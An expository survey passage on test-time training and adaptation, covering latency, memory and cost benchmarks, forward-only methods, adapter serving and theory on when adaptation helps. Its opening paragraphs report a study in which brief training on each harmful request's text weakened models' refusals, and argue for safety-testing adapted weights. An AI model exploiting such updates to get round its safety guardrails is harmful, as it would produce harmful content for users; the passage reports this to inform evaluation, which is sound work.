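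Even an update that lasts for one prompt can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) briefly trained seven models on the text of each harmful request before they answered it, with no harmful examples added. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17% on average. The rates for the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, barely changed. Results for the smaller models varied with the length of training. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 0% to 16% after one gradient step but was at only 2% after ten. The test had 50 requests, so each one changes a model's rate by two percentage points.

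A safety test of the source model therefore covers only the weights it started with. Antonelli and colleagues call for testing models with their own updates applied. For an episodic method, testers can update the model on each test prompt as usual before scoring its answer. Online adaptation is harder to test because the weights depend on everything the model has processed so far, so testers would have to repeat the checks at intervals on realistic streams. The choice of stream also matters, since a check after training on mathematics alone would have missed most of the increase that Khattar and colleagues found with ordinary instructions.

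## What adaptation costs in time, memory and money

A frozen classifier runs each input through its layers once, in a forward pass, to produce an answer. Test-time training usually adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the loss to find the gradient. Some methods add much more computation, such as SAR, which computes up to two gradients per step, and MEMO, which runs many altered copies of each image through the network.

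The backward pass also takes memory, because it reuses intermediate results of the forward pass, which a frozen network can discard as it goes. Training only a few weights does not avoid this. Tent trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-0*, ran a vision transformer on an A100 graphics processor and measured 819 MB of memory without adaptation and 5,165 MB with Tent. CoTTA, which also runs a teacher model, needed 16,836 MB.

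Adaptation can delay the current answer, the next input, or both. The table shows both delays in milliseconds per batch, as measured by Sreeram and colleagues for a ResNet-50 processing batches of 64 images on an RTX 4080 graphics card. CMF is a gradient method that uses a Kalman-style filter to keep the adapted weights close to those of the source model.

| Method | Until the answer | From the answer until the next batch can start | Total |
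|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 38.7 | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| Refreshed statistics | 41.0 | 0.0 | 41.1 |
| Tent | 41.1 | 56.1 | 97.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.1 | 56.6 | 97.7 |
| CMF | 41.1 | 119.0 | 160.1 |
| SAR | 41.1 | 154.1 | 195.2 |

The gradient methods return predictions almost as fast as the frozen network because they predict first and train afterwards. Training would cause no delay if a batch arrived once a minute, but with continuous video the next batch would have to wait for it to finish. EATA's filter saves no time here because the software computes gradients even for the images that the filter excludes.

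### When the data do not wait

Most benchmarks wait for the method to finish each batch before supplying the next. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) removes this pause. In its test, batches arrive as fast as the frozen model can process them. A method that takes three times as long adapts to one batch in three, and the most recently adapted model classifies the other two.

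Tent is about three times as slow as the stream, MEMO is 54 times as slow, and DDA is 810 times as slow. DDA cleans up each image with a diffusion model and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. SHOT trains the whole feature extractor to make confident but varied predictions. The table gives average error rates in percent for a ResNet-50 on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream does not wait |
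|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Refreshed statistics | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| SHOT (2020) | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent (2020) | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR (2023) | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA (2022) | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| DDA (2023) | 64.4 | 82.0 |
| MEMO (2021) | 76.3 | 81.9 |

SAR's lead over Tent and SHOT disappears, and MEMO and DDA adapt to so few images that they do no better than the frozen model. SHOT even improves slightly when it skips batches. The ranking also depends on the speed of the stream. SAR came second of five methods at an eighth of full speed or slower, but fourth at half speed or faster. EATA was the best at every speed.

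Most of the methods still beat the frozen model under time pressure, though by less. RoTTA, which adapts using a balanced memory of past inputs, did worse than the frozen model. On CIFAR-10-C streams with changing class frequencies, it cut the error from 43.5% to 26.5% when the stream paused for adaptation. Without the pause, the error rose to 49.0%, probably because the memory held a less varied set of images.

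### Deadlines, impatient users and fixed budgets

Alfarra and colleagues assume that a second copy of the model can make predictions for the missed batches without using extra resources, but a small device may not have room for that copy. Tempora, a benchmark by Sreeram and colleagues, allows only one model, gives time limits in milliseconds or seconds, and scores methods in three situations.

In the first situation, there are hard deadlines. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and a busy system can keep only the newest one waiting. Any batch it drops counts as wrong. If a method serves a share $\alpha$ of the batches and classifies those with accuracy $a$, its score is $\alpha a$. To beat a frozen model with accuracy $a_0$ that serves every batch, it needs

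$$a>\frac{a_0}{\alpha}.$$

A method that serves half the batches must therefore be twice as accurate on them as the frozen model to match it overall. If the frozen model is right 18% of the time, the method has to reach 36%. At full stream speed, Tent served 41% of the batches, so it needed an accuracy of about 44% but reached only 40.3%. EATA without its penalty needed nearly the same accuracy and just exceeded it, at 45.6%. CMF served a quarter of the batches and would have needed 72%. If the frozen model is right more than half the time, as it was on brightened images (59.1%), no method that serves half the batches can beat it.

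The second situation has a user who submits a new batch as soon as the last answer arrives, and who values late answers less. Each answer's accuracy is multiplied by

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $d$ is the extra delay, $\lambda$ is the frozen model's time (39.9 milliseconds, with a margin for slow batches) and $T$ is the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. With Tent, the user waits for the previous update to finish and then for the answer, about 57 milliseconds longer than with the frozen model. If $T$ is 100 milliseconds, $\kappa$ is 0.51, and Tent's accuracy of 42.9% gives a score of 22.0%.

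The third situation limits the total time spent on adaptation, as on a drone that has to save its battery. The method adapts the model until this time runs out, and the model's weights then stay fixed for the rest of the stream. The score is the average accuracy over the whole stream.

The table gives average scores in percent over the 15 corruptions. A frozen model takes about 31 seconds to process each stream of 781 batches. NEO is a gradient-free method that subtracts a running average from the features before the final layer.

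| Method | No time limit | Deadlines, full speed | Deadlines, quarter speed | Value halves at 100 ms | Value halves at 1 s | Budget of 1 s | Budget of 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Refreshed statistics | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 42.9 | 22.0 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 40.6 |
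| EATA without its penalty | 48.4 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 24.7 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 46.9 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 48.9 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 0.5 | 46.6 |

Each method had 240 timed tests, one for each combination of 16 time limits and 15 corruptions. CMF was the most accurate method on ten corruptions without time limits, but it lost 211 of the timed tests and was less accurate than the frozen model in 79. EATA without its penalty was never the most accurate without time limits, but it won 103 timed tests, mostly under moderate time limits.

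LAME did worse than the frozen model in all 240 cases. It relies on neighbouring images showing the same objects, and these streams were in random order. Time pressure is not the main reason, since LAME adds less than two milliseconds per batch and also did worse without a time limit, at 17.4%.

The table's near-zero scores with a one-second budget make a short period of training look more harmful than it is. The gradient methods had discarded the normalisation statistics from training, and when the budget ran out they froze with statistics from too few batches. When Sreeram and colleagues let EATA keep the training statistics, its score on images with impulse noise rose from 0.5% to 22.7%.

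The deadline results also allow a rough estimate of how much more hardware adaptation needs. The graphics card can process up to 1,604 images per second with the frozen model, enough for about 53 cameras at 30 frames per second. CMF takes about four times as long per batch, so the same card could handle only about 13 cameras.

### Adapting without a backward pass

It is possible to estimate how the loss changes with the weights using forward passes alone. The method moves the weights a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $z$, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

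$$\hat g=\frac{\ell(\theta+\mu z)-\ell(\theta-\mu z)}{2\mu}\,z.$$

This is a zeroth-order method because it uses only loss values, not derivatives. If $\mu=0.06$ and the loss is 1.00 on the plus side and 1.06 on the minus side, the fraction is −0.5. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.002 then moves the weights by $0.001z$, towards the plus side, where the loss is lower.

EVA-0, the method from Chen and colleagues, gets both an update and a prediction from these two passes. Its prediction is the average of the two outputs, which cancels most of the effect of the perturbation, so it doesn't need a third pass with the unperturbed weights. It also uses a separate random direction for each image, because a single direction for the whole batch would give the slope along that direction only, however many images the batch contained. In one test, separate directions raised the similarity between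 the estimated gradient and the true one from 0.015 to 0.190.

A model can lower its entropy by scaling up all its logits, which makes every prediction more confident without changing any of them. Zeroth-order updates are more prone to this than ordinary gradient updates, so EVA-0 rescales the two outputs to the same size before it compares their entropies. Random steps also gradually move the weights away from the source model. EVA-0 counters this by pulling the weights back by 0.1% after each update and by testing the direction towards the source model on one image in 64. A ResNet-50 adapting to 15 corruptions in a row without resets scored 45.6% with these corrections and 40.8% without them.

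Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, use the curvature of the loss to choose the random directions. They trained a small adapter inside a vision transformer and found that the loss curved strongly in only a few directions, which changed slowly during adaptation. Their method, CAZO, therefore perturbs weights less where the loss is sharply curved and more where it is flat. It estimates the curvature for each weight from a running average $D_j$ of the squared gradient estimates and draws that weight's perturbation with variance $1/D_j$. A weight with four times the $D_j$ of another typically gets perturbations half as large. CAZO averages the gradient estimates over several directions, each of which requires two forward passes.

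Both studies measured the time and memory needed to process 50,000 corrupted images with a vision transformer. Chen and colleagues used an A100 GPU, and Zhang and colleagues used an H20. FOA and ZOA are earlier forward-only methods.

| Processor | Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Frozen | 1 | 0 | 115 | 819 | 55.5 |
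| A100 | Tent | 1 | 1 | 245 | 5,165 | 59.6 |
| A100 | DeYO | 1–2 | 0–1 | 355 | 5,350 | 65.7 |
| A100 | FOA | 28 | 0 | 3,597 | 831 | 66.3 |
| A100 | EVA-0 | 2 | 0 | 241 | 822 | 66.7 |
| H20 | Frozen | 1 | 0 | 93 | 1,543 | 55.5 |
| H20 | Tent | 1 | 1 | 210 | 6,404 | 59.8 |
| H20 | EATA | 1 | 0–1 | 346 | 6,696 | 66.8 |
| H20 | ZOA | 2 | 0 | 398 | 1,660 | 67.5 |
| H20 | CAZO, two directions | 4 | 0 | 417 | 1,693 | 65.2 |
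| H20 | CAZO, twenty directions | 40 | 0 | 3,127 | 1,695 | 69.0 |

The memory savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy rankings are less certain. ZOA scored 67.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 61.3% in Chen and colleagues', a bigger gap than most differences between methods. EATA, which Chen and colleagues left out of their comparison, did about as well as EVA-0. CAZO's best result took 34 times as long as the frozen model, which is too slow for most live streams. The curvature estimate seems to help, since plain zeroth-order updates with the same 40 passes reached only 62.9%.

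Forward-only methods such as EVA-0 aren't necessarily faster than methods that use backpropagation, such as Tent. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, EVA-0 and Tent each processed 14 images per second, compared with 29 for the frozen model. EVA-0 used 919 MB of memory and Tent used 3,425 MB, while CoTTA ran out of memory. EVA-0 also needs two forward passes before it can produce a prediction, whereas Tent needs only one.

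### Serving different weights to different users

A language model server saves money by processing many requests together. It multiplies each weight matrix $W$ by the vectors of all the requests in one large operation. If every request has its own version of $W$, the server has to do a separate multiplication for each.

Small adapters avoid most of this extra work. With LoRA, the output for request $i$ is

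$$Wx_i+B_iA_ix_i .$$

The server can still compute $Wx_i$ for all users at once, but it can't include the second term in that operation because the term's matrices differ for each user (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). The second term adds little work, though, because $A_i$ and $B_i$ hold far fewer numbers than $W$.

Adapters also make storage manageable. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a typical adapter as about 1% of the model's size. In its example, each adapter takes 2 GB, so five hundred take 1 TB. At that ratio, five hundred full copies of the model would take about 100 TB.

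Special GPU programs can compute many users' adapter terms together, though mixing adapters of different ranks slows down the lower-rank ones. The adapters also take up GPU memory that is needed for the base model and each conversation's stored keys and values. In the systems that *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes, a request has to queue if its adapter doesn't fit in memory. Most servers batch only LoRA adapters. *Scute* (2026) extends batching to other types, and generating text with four or five types mixed together took 5–17% longer than with LoRA alone.

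All these systems are built for adapters that stay fixed while the model writes its answer, but some forms of TTT change the weights as it writes. One request may be updating its weights while another is only reading its own, and careless batching could apply an update to the wrong user's weights. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) gives each request's weights an owner and a version number. Its server batches reads together and updates together, and saves each update only to its owner's weights.

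The RW-TTT test used a model with 4 billion parameters and eight simultaneous requests, each with fast weights that change after every 128 tokens. Processing the requests one at a time produced 29.5 tokens per second in total. Running three copies of the model on the same processor raised this to 79.8, and RW-TTT reached 274.6 with about the same memory as the three copies. At a fixed hourly price for the processor, RW-TTT's cost per token is about a ninth of that of processing requests one at a time. Its throughput fell to about 175 tokens per second when many updates came close together. The measurements leave out the time spent reading the prompts, and the main comparison has no frozen model, so it doesn't show how much overhead the updates themselves add.

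### Using a larger model or updating less often

The time spent adapting a small model could instead go into running a larger one. On Sreeram and colleagues' graphics card, a frozen vision transformer took 98.5 milliseconds per batch and classified 55.5% of the corrupted images correctly. The ResNet-50 reached 48.4% in 97.7 milliseconds with EATA's filtered loss, and 49.1% in 160 milliseconds with CMF. The two networks also differ in design and training, so size alone may not explain the gap. Adding NEO to the transformer raised its accuracy to 59.2% and added only 0.3 milliseconds per batch.

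Developers often fit models onto devices with little memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which usually lowers accuracy and makes backward passes impractical. Chen and colleagues found that a 6-bit version of their transformer scored 47.7% when frozen and 59.9% with EVA-0. The adapted model's score was 4.4 points higher than that of the frozen 32-bit version, though EVA-0 needs two passes per image.

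Adapting briefly and then freezing the weights can also save most of the added computation time. Applying EATA's filtered loss to every batch of a Tempora stream adds about 45 seconds. When limited to 8 seconds, the method adapts to fewer than a fifth of the batches and still achieves 95% of the accuracy gain. Each of these streams has only one type of corruption, so in changing conditions the system would also have to detect when to start adapting again.

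Periodic retraining spreads its computation over all the predictions made before the next round. Based on the runtimes in the SWIFT forecasting study, training once on a whole dataset takes less total time than adapting for every request if the model makes about eight or more forecasts.

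## When adaptation beats a frozen model

Training at test time may improve on a frozen model for two reasons. An update can correct for a shift in conditions since training. It can also specialise the model for the current input, which helps if the model lacks the capacity to handle every input well, even under familiar conditions. If updates only corrected shifts, they would gain nothing on test data that resemble the training data. If specialisation also matters, some gain should remain on such data, and it should shrink as models get larger.

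### Correcting a shift

A correction based on a few test inputs is itself imprecise, so it pays only if the shift is large enough. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, calculate the threshold for a simple classifier whose input is a single number. Inputs from two equally common classes cluster around $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the frozen classifier puts the boundary between the classes at zero. Then every input shifts by the same amount. The adapted classifier moves its boundary to the mean of a batch of $B$ unlabelled inputs, which beats the frozen boundary only if the shift is larger than about

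$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{B}}.$$

With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, adaptation beats the frozen model when the shift exceeds 0.56 for a batch of 16, or 0.28 for a batch of 64. For smaller shifts, the random error in the batch mean does more harm than the shift. This error is large partly because a batch rarely contains equal numbers of both classes.

Experiments on CIFAR-10-C show a similar pattern. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a WideResNet on all 75 combinations of 15 corruptions and five severities. They used 10,000 images for each combination and started each time from a fresh copy of the source model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

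| Severity | Frozen | Refreshed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Tent gained 13.3 points on average, but refreshing the statistics alone gained 12.2. The gradient steps added half a point at the lowest severity and almost two points at the highest. Tent gained 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 5 on weather effects, where the frozen model was already fairly accurate. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 67.0%.

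Tent did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions, and refreshed statistics did worse in seven. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. On slightly brightened images, refreshing the statistics lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and Tent lowered it by 1.1.

EATA, which skips some images when it updates, did almost nothing beyond refreshing the statistics. Its accuracy differed from that of refreshing alone by an average of 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filter that removes uncertain predictions, but the threshold of EATA's other filter is a more likely cause. That filter skipped any image whose class probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, this average is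 close to 10% for each class, so every possible prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and almost every image would be skipped. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a confident prediction would have a similarity of about 0.03 and pass. The result is weak evidence about EATA in general, because it probably reflects a threshold that does not suit ten classes.

Tent was also the only method that did not keep improving with larger batches. On six of the corruptions, its average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. A larger batch gives better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the decline at 512. The study used one network and one benchmark of artificial corruptions.

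### Specialising a model

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specialization after Generalization* that test-time training can help even when there is no distribution shift and the model trains only on data it has already seen. Their reason is that today's large models still have too little capacity to fit everything at once.

One explanation for why adaptation helps assumes that a network represents each concept, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in its feature space. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The network can still tell concepts apart because any one input involves only a few of them. However, the final layer has to give every concept the right influence on the answer, and overlapping concepts interfere. If the model trains briefly on examples similar to the test input, it only has to get the influence of the concepts in those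 examples right.

In a simple case that Hübotter and colleagues construct, a single final layer for all inputs has an average squared error of

$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1},$$

where $d_1$ is the number of concepts and $d_2$ the number of feature dimensions. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. With 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, the error is 0.875, so the layer has learned very little. For a layer trained on $k$ neighbours of the test input, the error is at most proportional to

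$$\frac{\sigma^2\,s\log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $s$ is the number of concepts active in one input and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. The number of concepts matters much less here. With $s=16$, doubling it from 4,096 to 8,192 raises this bound by only 12.5%.

The bound assumes that inputs with similar features involve similar concepts, that a few concepts are enough to explain a neighbourhood, and that training finds a solution that relies on only a few. Hübotter and colleagues tested these assumptions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They trained it on CLIP features of ImageNet photographs, with 4,096 entries standing in for concepts and 16 active per image. For each test image, they then trained a linear classifier on the 50 most similar training images.

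About 180 concepts were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood, but a classifier that used a learned selection of about 40 scored about 72.6%, as did one trained on the dense features the autoencoder reconstructs. The two agreed on about 89% of images. Classifiers trained on the whole dataset scored 71.3–71.5%, and using only the concepts active in the test image gave 71.5%, almost no gain. These results support the assumptions, although the dictionary entries only approximate whatever concepts the network really uses.

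A further test shows a drawback of specialisation. The table gives accuracy in percent for final layers trained on the original features. For the last column, the researchers applied each of ten specialised layers to the entire test set.

| Dataset | One layer for all inputs | Specialised for each test image | Specialised layer on its own neighbours | Specialised layer on all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
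| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.57 | 99.01 | 100.00 | 36.38 |
| ImageNet | 78.33 | 79.39 | 95.19 | 77.04 |

Specialising a layer to one input improves predictions near that input and worsens them elsewhere, so this kind of training has to restart from the source model for each input.

The gain also shrank as models grew, as expected from the capacity explanation, for digit classifiers, ImageNet classifiers and Qwen2.5 language models. The language models trained on 50 similar passages before predicting each text. The largest one adapted had 7 billion parameters, so the trend at larger sizes is an extrapolation. Training on too few neighbours made the estimates noisy, while training on too many brought in irrelevant concepts.

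This theory covers methods that retrieve labelled examples or similar text, such as Hardt and Sun's. It does not explain why predicting rotations or lowering entropy should help, since those methods have no labelled neighbours. When the retrieved text contains material new to the model, as GitHub code was to GPT-2, the improvement may also have other causes.

### How many steps to take

*A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) considers a model that trains on the solved examples in its prompt. The method first measures the frozen model's error on each example, with that example removed from the prompt. It then updates some of the weights to correct these errors, which should help with the new question if the same correction suits it. The paper works out the best number of gradient steps, since too few leave errors uncorrected and too many fit noise.

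Wakayama splits the errors into independent patterns, called directions. A direction's strength $s$ measures how strongly the chosen weights can change the predictions along it. With step size $r$, taking $T$ steps multiplies the observed errors in that direction by

$$q_T(s)=\frac{1-(1-rs)^T}{s}$$

before applying them to the new question. The ideal factor is

$$q^*(s)=\frac{1}{s+n},$$

where $n$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the observed errors. More noise calls for a smaller correction.

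With $s=1$ and $r=0.5$, each step removes half of the remaining error on the examples. One step gives a factor of 0.5 and five steps give 0.97. The table shows the squared difference from the ideal factor.

| Noise-to-signal ratio $n$ | Ideal factor | No update | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

At $n=1$, half of the observed error is noise, so one step, which corrects half of the error, is ideal. Five steps are barely better than no update. At $n=3$, one step overshoots the ideal correction by as much as no update falls short of it, and five steps are much worse than no update. A single step of half the size would be ideal. No fixed number of steps at a fixed step size can suit both prompts.

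The total error is the sum of these squared differences over all directions, with more weight on directions that affect the new question. An update can therefore fit the examples well without helping on the new question. If the chosen weights can't produce the necessary correction, more steps won't help.

Nobody knows $n$ in advance, but it can be estimated from the examples. Each number of steps is ideal under a particular assumption about the size of the true errors. Wakayama calculates how probable the observed errors would be under each assumption and picks the number of steps whose assumption makes them most probable.

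In a test with the small language model distilgpt2, each prompt had ten examples of a rule such as "add 3 to the digit, starting again at 0 after 9". In some tasks, each answer had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. Over 2,000 tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0747 without updates, 0.0734 with eight update steps on every prompt, and 0.0719 when the method chose the number of steps for each prompt. Choosing the number of steps reduced the error by only 4% compared with no updates, but its advantage over always taking eight steps was statistically significant. As the theory predicts, the method tended to take fewer steps on noisy prompts. In another test, updating the parts of the network most relevant to the question worked better than updating the parts that best fitted the examples.

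The theory assumes squared-error loss, normally distributed errors, and updates small enough that predictions change roughly in proportion to the weights. It best fits brief LoRA training on solved examples. It fits TTRL less well because TTRL trains for many passes on rewards, and Tent less well because Tent has no labelled errors to correct. The mathematical guarantee for the method of choosing $T$ covers how well the chosen model explains errors on the examples, but not how accurately it answers the question.

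### Recovering after a shift

In a stream, the speed of adaptation matters as well as its eventual benefit. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study how many batches an online method needs to recover after conditions change. Their starting point resembles Sun and colleagues' result that a proxy step helps when its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the true one. They assume that, near the source model's weights,

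$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ \ge\ \alpha\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta,$$

where $\psi$ is the proxy loss, $\ell$ is the true loss, $\alpha$ is the strength of their alignment and $\zeta$ allows for some mismatch.

The mismatch creates an error floor. At the minimum of the proxy loss, its gradient is zero, so the condition only ensures that $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$ is at most $\zeta/\alpha$. The true loss could still fall further, but the proxy gives no indication of how. Zhou and colleagues can guarantee recovery only to a target error $\epsilon$ of at least

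$$\frac{2\zeta}{\alpha\mu\delta},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the losses curve and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of missing the target. With $\zeta=0.001$, $\alpha=0.2$, $\mu=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the floor is 0.1, however long the stream. They measure $\epsilon$ relative to the best that the proxy can achieve near the source model. Recovery in this sense therefore does not by itself mean that the adapted model beats the frozen one.

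Above the floor, the number of batches needed grows roughly as

$$\tau\ \propto\ \frac{1}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves the recovery time, and doubling the alignment cuts it to a quarter. The size of the shift adds only a logarithmic factor. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the mismatch is negligible, no method that sees only noisy proxy gradients can do substantially better than this. In a one-dimensional simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 322 steps at an alignment of 0.05, 77 at 0.1 and 19 at 0.2.

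Correlated inputs slow recovery because they carry less information. If the dependence between inputs $i$ places apart is at most $\varrho^i$, a batch may be worth only

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B}{1+\dfrac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}}$$

independent inputs. With $\varrho=0.25$, the divisor is 5, and a batch of 64 may be worth about 13. Recovery could then take five times as long. This is a worst case for that degree of dependence, since the formula comes from an upper bound on the noise.

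A model spends at most a fraction $\delta+(K+1)\tau/T$ of its time above its target error, where $K$ is the number of shifts, $T$ is the number of batches in the stream, and $\tau$ is the number of batches the model needs to recover. If recovery takes 100 batches and the stream has 10,000, the bound with nine shifts is $\delta$ plus 10 percentage points. With 99 shifts, the bound reaches 100% and gives no guarantee, because the next shift may come before the model has recovered from the last.

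Zhou and colleagues also measured alignment for Tent, using the true labels. On ImageNet-C, they varied how strongly images of the same class clustered in the stream.

| Clustering by class | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Mild | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
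| Very strong | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

Tent collapsed when the average gradient alignment turned negative. But alignment does not predict how much Tent gains from one dataset to another. Tent gained 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, where alignment was only 0.066, and 14.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, where alignment was 0.705. Misaligned gradients also may not be the only cause of the collapse. In Gong and colleagues' tests on correlated streams, refreshed normalization statistics caused most of Tent's damage.

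This theory assumes that the proxy loss is bowl-shaped around the source model and that the weights stay in that region. However, entropy has a separate minimum for each class that the model could predict for every input, and a collapsing model moves towards one of these minima. The theory therefore excludes collapse, the failure that online methods most need to avoid and that periodic resets try to prevent. Its guarantee for a whole stream also weakens when a single change is large, because the lowest target error it covers grows with the largest jump between batches. This makes the theory more useful for gradual drift than for regime shifts.

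### Training on examples or placing them in the input

A frozen language model can learn from solved examples in its input, so training on the examples should be compared with simply including them. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Each task is to predict a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers, with weights that differ from task to task. The model has $c$ solved examples in its input and takes one gradient step on $k$ others.

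Suppose that there is no noise and that pretraining covered all kinds of weighted sum equally. Relative to the error from always predicting zero, the frozen model's error is then about $d/(c+d)$. The gradient step reduces it by about

$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{c+d}\right)^3 .$$

If $c$ and $k$ both equal $d$, training reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.44. If the input contains three times as many examples, the frozen model's error is 0.25, and even an unlimited number of training examples would reduce it by only 0.016. Training therefore helps most when the input contains few examples relative to the task's complexity.

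The $k$ training examples could instead have gone into the input. By the same formula, a frozen model pretrained for the longer input would have an error of 0.33 with all $2d$ examples, lower than the 0.44 with test-time training. In this idealised case, in-context learning uses the examples better than a single gradient step does.

Training has an advantage when the new task differs from those in pretraining. If one of the input numbers never mattered in the pretraining tasks, the frozen model ignores it, whatever the examples show. A gradient step can correct this. In the most extreme mismatch, starting from zero weights works better than starting from the pretrained ones. Even without a mismatch, starting from zero is better once $k$ exceeds about $(c+d)^2/(c+2d)$, or $1.33d$ when $c=d$, because one step cannot fully undo the pretrained weights. In experiments with a GPT-2 network under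 a shift in tasks, pretraining likewise helped when there were few training examples and hurt when there were many.

Gozeten and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that classifies rows of a table using labelled rows in its input. After training on 1,000 labelled rows, TabPFN with 200 rows in its input was nearly as accurate as the frozen model with 1,000. The researchers describe this as needing three to five times fewer samples, but the training still used 1,000 labels. The shorter input saves computation on later predictions, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length.

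Nonlinear tasks may favour training more. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, study tasks in which the answer is a curve applied to the input's component along one direction, and both the curve and the direction change between tasks. They prove that a one-layer transformer that trains on the examples can learn both. If the network is wide enough, its error approaches the noise level as the number of examples grows. The in-context mechanism from earlier theory leaves an error that more examples don't remove. That limit applies to one mechanism in a one-layer network, and a deep frozen transformer might learn the curve another way.

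These theories omit most of what makes large language models good at using examples, including many layers and written reasoning. The most direct evidence about such models is still Akyürek and colleagues' test on BIG-Bench Hard, where test-time training beat in-context learning on average but not on every task. *Nested Learning* (2025) classifies test-time training as in-context learning that stores the context in the weights, because the knowledge disappears when the context does. That fits episodic adaptation but not online adaptation, where updates persist from one input to the next.

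### Deciding whether to adapt without labels

These results describe when adaptation helps, but a deployed system has to decide whether to adapt without knowing the true answers. Jhawar and Wang show that unlabelled data sometimes cannot settle the question. In their two-class example with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the mean of a very large batch could rise from 0 to 1 either because every input has risen by 1, or because the positive class now makes up 75% of the inputs while the distribution within each class is unchanged. The table gives the resulting error rates in percent, calculated from their model.

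| What changed | Boundary stays at 0 | Boundary moves to the batch mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every input rose by 1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| The positive class became more common | 2.3 | 11.9 |

A system that monitors only the mean can't distinguish these cases, so it can't determine whether to move the boundary. Monitoring the full distribution would distinguish them, because the two clusters are in different places. Under a pure concept shift, even the full distribution doesn't help, and a system that has to choose between two equally likely cases will be wrong at least half the time.

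The order of the inputs can matter too. Jhawar and Wang tested the same images in different orders, using CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, a set of images in several visual styles. Reordering the images could change which worked best among the frozen model, refreshed statistics, Tent and two other methods. A summary that ignores order can't show this effect. Tracking how the frozen model's outputs changed along the stream helped in these matched tests, but could stop helping when the streams varied in other ways.

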